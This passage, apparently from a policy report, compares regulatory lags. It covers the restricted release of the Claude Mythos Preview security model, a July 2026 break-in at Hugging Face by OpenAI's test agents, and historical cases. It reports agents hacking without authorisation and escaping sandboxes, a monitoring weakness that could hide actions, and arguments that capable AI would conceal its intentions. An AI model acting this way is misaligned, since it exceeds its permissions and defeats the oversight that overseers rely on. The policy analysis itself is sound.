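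There is a good argument for subsidising first jobs whatever the cause of the decline. A firm that trains a beginner pays for the training, but another firm may then hire that person away, so firms train too few people even in normal times. Remote work and AI both make the problem worse. Governments don't have to wait for economists to settle which is responsible, although Lambert and Schindler are right that the answer affects how much more governments need to do. If remote work is the main cause, firms can fix much of the problem by managing beginners better.

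## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: whether defenders could use a head start

Workers have mostly had to adjust to AI after employers began using it, but some defenders in computer security got a few months' notice. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model first to organisations that could fix the flaws.

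### The restricted release

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a program's developers never intended, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. Finding serious ones used to require rare expertise, so many went unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in a widely used video program for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

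*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic attributes this skill to the model's general ability to write code and reason about it. Other developers were therefore likely to reach the same ability just by making their models better at programming.

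Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, but did not offer it to the public. These organisations could use the model to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it moved these organisations into a wider scheme with three levels of access, which security professionals have to qualify for.

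No law required any of this. The developer chose to hold back, as Paul Berg did when he decided not to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria, and the value of that choice depended on how soon others could build a similar model.

### Outside tests

Anthropic sells the model, so its own account needs checking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude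 Opus 4.6.

By May AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

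AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of security tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

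The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model started with access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's April results are evidence against that denial, although they measured attacks more than finding vulnerabilities. But by June, when he wrote, GPT-5.5 had matched the score of the Mythos version AISI first tested.

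### How long was the buffer?

Anthropic was trying to use what Helen Toner named the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). This is the time between the first AI system with a dangerous capability and the wide availability of that capability. She argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper, so trying to keep that ability from criminals forever would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She would rather delay its spread for a while and use the time to strengthen defences. Better forecasts would also help, since people could start preparing before the first dangerous model existed.

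Toner warned that the buffer might be too short or the necessary changes too hard. She also limited the argument to people misusing AI, and was much less hopeful about AI systems acting outside human control. The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that July raised this second danger.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for deciding how to use a head start. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Measures can discourage harmful use (criminal penalties), stop an attempt from succeeding (software repairs) or limit the damage afterwards (backups).

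The buffer for Mythos Preview ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because users can then remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the usual delay in July 2026. It tested two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well:

| Open-weight model | Security puzzles | Simulated attacks |
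|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind | Just under 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months behind | Below a model released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, compared GLM-5.2's general abilities to those of a model released about six months earlier.

The buffer would end between early August and early November 2026 if it lasted four to seven months from 7 April, or between October 2026 and February 2027 if the older gap held. Both ranges are extrapolations, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump. In August the two institutes tested Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, and found it still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The buffer therefore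 lasted at least about four months, though it may have been shorter against attackers who could get round the safeguards on a commercial model such as GPT-5.5.

Once the buffer ends, the capability is also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Finding and reporting flaws

In that time, defenders have to find the flaw, report it to whoever maintains the software, write a fix, release it, and get people to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, most of them in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

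Reporting flaws is slower than finding them because someone has to check that each one is real. Anthropic hired six security firms to check flaws found in open-source software, and they could not keep up. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers unchecked, often because the maintainers have asked for them.

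Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the programme's first public counts to other open-source developers in May. Comparing them with Anthropic's counts for November shows how the work has gone:

| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
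| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

The backlog is smaller than it looks, because many of the reports are wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, received 45 reports. He had analysed 34 of them by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar problem with the severity ratings. Among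 flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. But even if half of the outstanding reports were worthless, the rest would still take nearly two years to clear.

The number of fixes is uncertain too. In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with the 629 on its summary page. Only 15 of the 217 were new since September. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions when the magazine published its article. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed 4% or 12% of what Anthropic reported. Either figure could be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

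### Writing and releasing the fix

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic's May update. That is quick for one flaw, but open-source maintainers are often volunteers with many flaws to fix, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies working on their own code fixed many more. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool used a publicly available model to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had by then fixed 97 of the programme's findings.

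Software companies also began releasing fixes faster. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle went from quarterly to monthly security updates. Microsoft fixed about 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and more than 1,400 in October 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft attributes that volume to AI. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install fixes written by AI before its engineers have finished testing them.

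Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because they can use it to find the flaw. By November 2026 Google had found at least one group of attackers whose AI could turn a new fix into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Anyone who has not installed the fix by the time the attack works is worse off than before the fix was released.

### Installing it

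Installing fixes depends on millions of separate owners. The telecoms company Verizon studies this every year across more than 13,000 organisations. For flaws that the US government had listed because attackers were already using them, the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, CyberScoop reports. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) says the researchers blamed the growing difficulty of keeping up with fixes more than AI help for attackers.

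Administrators sometimes have good reason to delay updates. In April 2026, a Microsoft security update could make some of the servers that control company networks restart endlessly, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency correction. Installing every update immediately is risky for hospitals and banks, so they test updates first, and testing 1,400 fixes is a lot of work.

Some fixes are also hard to install everywhere they are needed. Java runs on many company servers. On 17 November researchers revealed a flaw in it because the details had leaked, and Java's developers released a fix that afternoon. But organisations keep copies of Java in many places, often bundled inside other software, and Hackaday notes that the tools usually used to scan for outdated components won't detect this flaw. Administrators have to find and replace every copy that could be vulnerable.

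Old equipment is an even worse problem. In November 2026 the manufacturer SonicWall told customers to replace its sixth-generation firewalls immediately, which means that people were still relying on them. The same month, the head of Deutsche Telekom's connected-devices business gave an interview about machines that run for 20 years and are forgotten by their owners. Microsoft extended free updates for Windows 10 until October 2027 because so many people had not moved to a newer version.

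Installation can be very fast when one company controls it. In October a researcher showed that anyone could work out the secret keys an Indian company used to vouch for websites. Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours of the report, and Mozilla took less than three. The Chicago exchange also had this kind of control when it paused trading in 2010.

### How much time attackers need

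Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the fix was released. In 2024 it came an average of one day before the fix, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before.

Together with Verizon's 43 days, this suggests that a typical organisation is exposed for about seven weeks. This estimate is rough because one figure is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different sets of flaws. Both also cover only flaws that somebody attacked, which are rare. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of those that attackers are using. An administrator who fixes those 200 first avoids much of the danger. The US government has started to demand quick fixes from its own agencies, and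 gave them three days to fix a flaw it listed on 9 November.

Installing fixes faster can't help against attacks that begin before a fix exists. The best argument for giving defenders early access is that it could help them find such flaws first, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them in time. From early September, suspected Chinese spies used a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers. Its owner, Broadcom, had been one of Anthropic's launch partners since April, but didn't release a fix until more than two months after the attacks began.

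### Did defenders gain a lead?

The case that defenders used the head start rests mainly on large software companies. Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and knew of attacks on only one of the nearly 1,100 it fixed that month. Many of these flaws would otherwise still have been there when criminals first got a capable open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also cites the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on several tests, but its launch caused no catastrophe. This is reassuring about the danger, but it doesn't show that the head start prevented a catastrophe. The list of attacked flaws is also incomplete, since spies can go unnoticed for months.

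The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues the opposite. It says that reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to fix them stagnates, and that the backlog has already forced curl and others to close their programmes for receiving reports. Garrity similarly complains that the work of sorting good reports from bad is shifting onto the volunteers whom Anthropic had promised to help. Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. When it expanded its own programme, it said it would steadily move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

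The pessimists are right about the bottleneck, but their best figure for installation, 43 days, predates Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether owners have since become faster or slower. It also suggests that the buffer was long enough to fix a single flaw. Writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes six, which makes about two months, well within the four to seven months that AISI measured. Most of the lost time comes from reports waiting in a queue and from equipment that nobody updates.

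The head start was therefore real for users of a browser or operating system whose maker finds flaws, fixes them and sends out the updates itself. It was much smaller for software that depends on volunteers. Owners of old firewalls and forgotten devices gained almost nothing, and a longer head start would help them only if they used it to replace the equipment.

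## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: what governments did next

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse it. Three months later, on 11–13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI had not authorised the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

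The attack killed nobody, but it demonstrated a danger that had been mostly theoretical. People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a larger future danger while there is still time to act. They have long disagreed about whether governments would use that time. By early December, governments had had almost five months to respond to the attack.

### Pauses at OpenAI

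OpenAI could stop its own work without a vote or a court order. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training of its most capable models and was putting more resources into safety. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

It didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws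 before training resumed on 1 October.

The second pause therefore led to real repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when they were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

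### What officials did

Official responses took longer, and few of them obliged anyone to do anything.

| Date in 2026 | Official response | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | No |
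| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | No |
| 9 October | The White House tells AI companies to report incidents | Unclear, no penalty named |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, for those two companies |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces an AI task force | Creates no new duties for companies |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, an FTC spokesperson confirmed, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas demand documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The two companies must explain what they have done, but the subpoenas don't set a safety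 standard for what they do next. The investigation wasn't purely a response to the break-in, since Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Under the White House accord, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at the Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to watch them. He asked for more public reporting of incidents.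 The hearing ended without agreement on what to do.

The White House's reporting order has a more complicated history. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name comes from the administration's preferred term for AI. Four days later Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them.

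The next day the task force declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement specified no means of enforcement and no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement the task force's first "action".

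The White House took one day to issue an order in response to some unprocessed visa forms, but had issued no such order in the twelve weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be partly because the task force didn't exist until October. The forms had also gone to the government's own website, which probably made it harder to leave the problem to the companies.

The Justice Department's task force is mainly for coordination. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its plans to organise investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force's founding memorandum lists foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An agent that breaks into a company during a test, when its developer did not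 intend it to, does not fit neatly into this list.

### The bills in Congress

Congress produced proposals quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes what several of them would do:

| Bill | Announced | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July | Outside audits, safety assessments and incident reports; the commerce secretary could halt work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
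| AI Kill Switch Act | July | Companies must be able to shut their systems down; the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September | Federal standards for using AI agents securely |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | October | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents |

The break-in directly inspired some of these bills. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the kill-switch bill one week after Hugging Face's disclosure. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) also connects the Stop Rogue AI Act to the break-in. The AI Agent Accountability Act places the most blame on developers. A developer could be prosecuted if it had reason to know an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy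 Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

The FRONTIER Act was mostly written before the break-in, which gave its supporters a new argument for it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier draft on 4 June, five weeks before the break-in. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July. In the announcement by Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's news that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment.

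It also led them to ask for more. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September. But LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no step in Congress that summer after its referral to two committees on the day of its introduction.

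The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Much of the disagreement is over how far it should limit state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to be transparent about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

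Without the change, a weak federal law could have left Americans with less protection than some states already gave them. A single national rule has advantages for companies that operate in fifty states, but Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

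In the Senate, negotiators from both parties came close to announcing their own bill. Gold expected the announcement as early as mid-September (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). The senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

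In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse reports, citing people familiar with the Senate talks, that the main motive for them was the resignation of Jacob Coxon rather than the break-in. Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic with a public warning about AI.

Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, also pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that three Democrats introduced another bill in October. At the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

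### Rules that were already on the way

Several state laws and bills on advanced AI predate the break-in, though they could be mistaken for responses to it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to have safety plans and report serious incidents, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 was also under way before July. California legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors. The EU's power to fine developers began in August 2026, on a date set two years earlier.

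California also had a binding law on frontier models in force during the break-in. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Losing control of a model counts as one only if somebody dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So although legislators had foreseen loss of control in general, a company might not have to report a break-in like the one in July.

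Before July, the federal government had mostly been trying to stop such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The following February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Eight months later, the White House was telling companies to report incidents. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill.

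### Why the window closed

John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, which fits the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, is part of his explanation of why governments act on a problem at one moment and ignore it at another. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he distinguished three "streams" that run more or less independently:

- problems that officials are paying attention to;
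- proposals that specialists have worked out;
- politics, which includes the public mood, elections and who holds office.

A policy window opens when a problem has attention, someone has a workable proposal, and the people in power are receptive. A disaster can supply the attention, but little happens without the other two. Windows also close quickly, because the event drops out of the news, officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or the people who cared about it leave office.

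In July 2026 the problem had wide attention and the FRONTIER Act was nearly ready, but politics stood in the way. Trump, who could veto any bill, had repeatedly said that AI needed little regulation, and members of Congress were about to campaign for the November midterm elections. By 16 September, two months after the disclosure, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of acting before the elections as essentially gone. The White House accord can't have caused the stall, because the Senate talks had stopped by the day the companies signed, though it may have made some officials feel that they had dealt with the problem.

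Then the elections changed who was in power. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that in one exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The result isn't a clear verdict on the break-in, because many voters were angry about data centres. They passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. Still, although a change of personnel often closes a policy window, this one may have opened a new window for January.

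Members of Congress have begun to prepare for it. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. But the existing bills expire when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Trump could also still veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favor, the bills would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. That much Republican support is possible, since WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ted Cruz, a senior Republican senator, as hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk.

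### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

People who hope for a warning shot often have Chernobyl in mind. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and radioactive fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government didn't announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other provides for emergency help.

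Much of the speed came from preparation. The agency already existed, and diplomats could start from voluntary guidelines it had published on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions were also narrow. They dealt with telling other countries about accidents and did nothing to make reactors safer. Governments didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

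Seven years before Chernobyl, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, researchers have found no clear evidence that it killed anyone, and no international convention followed. Chernobyl killed people, but its fallout also crossed borders, which gave other countries a direct interest in a treaty. The contrast seems to support the view that only deaths move governments, but two accidents are too few to tell whether the deaths or the fallout mattered more.

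After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and before the end of 1979 the US industry had set up an institute to inspect its own plants. An accident without deaths can evidently lead to binding rules if a regulator already has the power to make them.

The Hugging Face break-in looks more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl, since it killed nobody and both companies are based in the United States. But no American agency has powers over AI developers comparable to the nuclear regulator's. The FTC could use its existing powers to demand documents, but the proposals for audits and emergency shutdowns had to go to Congress.

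### Do warning shots work?

Optimists think a visible incident makes action possible, because people who ignored an abstract argument can't ignore an event. The essayist Gwern Branwen and Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, doubt this and expect people to explain away an incident that kills nobody. People could say, for example, that the model had a bug, that the company was careless, or that it was only a test.

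This was partly right about the break-in. Few of the officials who spoke about it said that it didn't matter, but they fitted it into concerns they already had. Hawley treated the agents as a faulty product and wanted their makers to pay for the damage. The Justice Department planned for criminals and foreign powers. Subramanyam wanted rules on containment, which come closest to addressing what had gone wrong. The break-in largely settled whether there was a problem, but not what kind of problem it was, and each diagnosis leads to a different law.

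Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI able to defeat humanity would have good reason to hide its intentions until it could no longer be stopped. If so, the most dangerous systems would give no warning, and people would have to learn from weaker ones that behave differently.

The break-in can't test this, because OpenAI and Hugging Face caught the agents. It shows that systems well short of that level can misbehave in ways people can see, which is somewhat reassuring. But the weakness METR and Redwood found, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, suggests that whether people notice the next incident may depend on how careful the agents are.

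Five months is also too soon to conclude that the break-in failed as a warning. The United States enacted its 1938 drug law just over eight months after the FDA learned of the elixir deaths. Congress would have to pass an AI law by about the end of March 2027 to act as quickly after the break-in.

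## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Five months have passed without a federal law on AI agents, which is longer than the response to the flash crash took but shorter than the wait for the Factory Acts. The table compares all ten cases.

| Case | First credible warning | First serious harm | First effective rule | Lag | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factories | By 1802 | 1780s | 1833 | 31 years from the warning, about 50 from the harm | No |
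| American drugs | 1933 | 1937, earlier for some drugs | 1938 | 5 years from the warning, 8 months from the elixir | No |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | None known | Voluntary pause in 1974, guidelines in 1976 | 3 to 5 years | Nothing to undo |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | Late 1970s, noticed in 1985 | US spray-can ban by 1978, treaty in 1987 | 4 years to the ban, 13 to the treaty | The ozone layer over decades, the cancers never |
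| Covid-19 in Britain | End of January 2020 | March 2020 | 16–23 March 2020 | 45 to 52 days | No |
| Flash crash | 1987 crash | 6 May 2010 | Chicago pause already in place, share halts in June 2010 | Minutes for the pause, 5 weeks for the halts | Partly, by cancelling trades |
| EU AI Act (fake nude images) | From 2017 | By September 2023 | December 2026 | 39 months from the harm | No |
| AI and jobs | By 2020 | From 2022, cause disputed | None yet | 4 years so far | Partly, over about ten years |
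| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None clearly linked to it | No law, but the developer limited access at once | About 2 months to fix a flaw and install the fix | Flaws yes, stolen data no |
| Hugging Face break-in | By 2025 | July 2026 | None yet shown to work | Almost 5 months so far | Mostly |

The lags range from minutes to half a century, but they depend heavily on when the count starts, as the two figures for American drug law show. People who think governments are slow will tend to pick an earlier starting date than people who defend them.

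Governments usually took longer to act on a problem than to notice it. Parliament, Congress and the governments negotiating over ozone all knew of the danger for years before they agreed on a remedy. Covid-19 is a partial exception.

### Are these cases typical?

Famous cases are biased towards failure, and the largest collection of similar histories is no exception. The European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001, with 14 case studies that included asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors chose well-known hazards about which enough was known to judge how governments had dealt with them. They asked each author four questions:

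1. When did the first credible scientific warning come?
2. What did regulators and others do, or fail to do?
3. What were the costs and benefits, and who bore them?
4. What could future decision-makers learn?

Asbestos shows how long it could take to respond to harm. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp particles in asbestos dust were injuring workers. A century later, in 1998, the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the last common type. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

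The European Environment Agency added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning, second-hand smoke and other cases in 2013. By then it was giving authors seven questions and having outside experts review the chapters. In the historical health cases, it found more than enough evidence to have acted much earlier, as well as slow or obstructive companies. The 2001 volume had already concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information, which is consistent with the long decision lags in the table.

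However, the editors say that all 14 original cases were "false negatives", dangers that governments had wrongly treated as harmless. Many of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote about ozone, had helped discover the ozone hole. The European Environment Agency says the project illustrates how costly it is to neglect precaution.

Even this collection mentions some successes. In the early 1970s the United States banned meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a fatal brain disease, from human food and animal feed. The European Environment Agency thinks the ban may have helped the country avoid mad cow disease, which nobody had yet identified.

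### Leaded petrol, 1922–2021

Leaded petrol is the clearest example of an ignored warning. Herbert Needleman and David Gee tell its history in *Lessons from health hazards*, part of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. Needleman is hardly neutral, since his own research helped to discredit leaded petrol, but the main events are on the public record.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who later invented CFCs, found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. The next year a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets and endanger the public. When the surgeon general asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the danger seriously but had no experimental data.

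In late 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate. Five died at one New Jersey plant and at least six more at two other sites. Newspapers ran pictures of workers in straitjackets, and New York banned leaded petrol.

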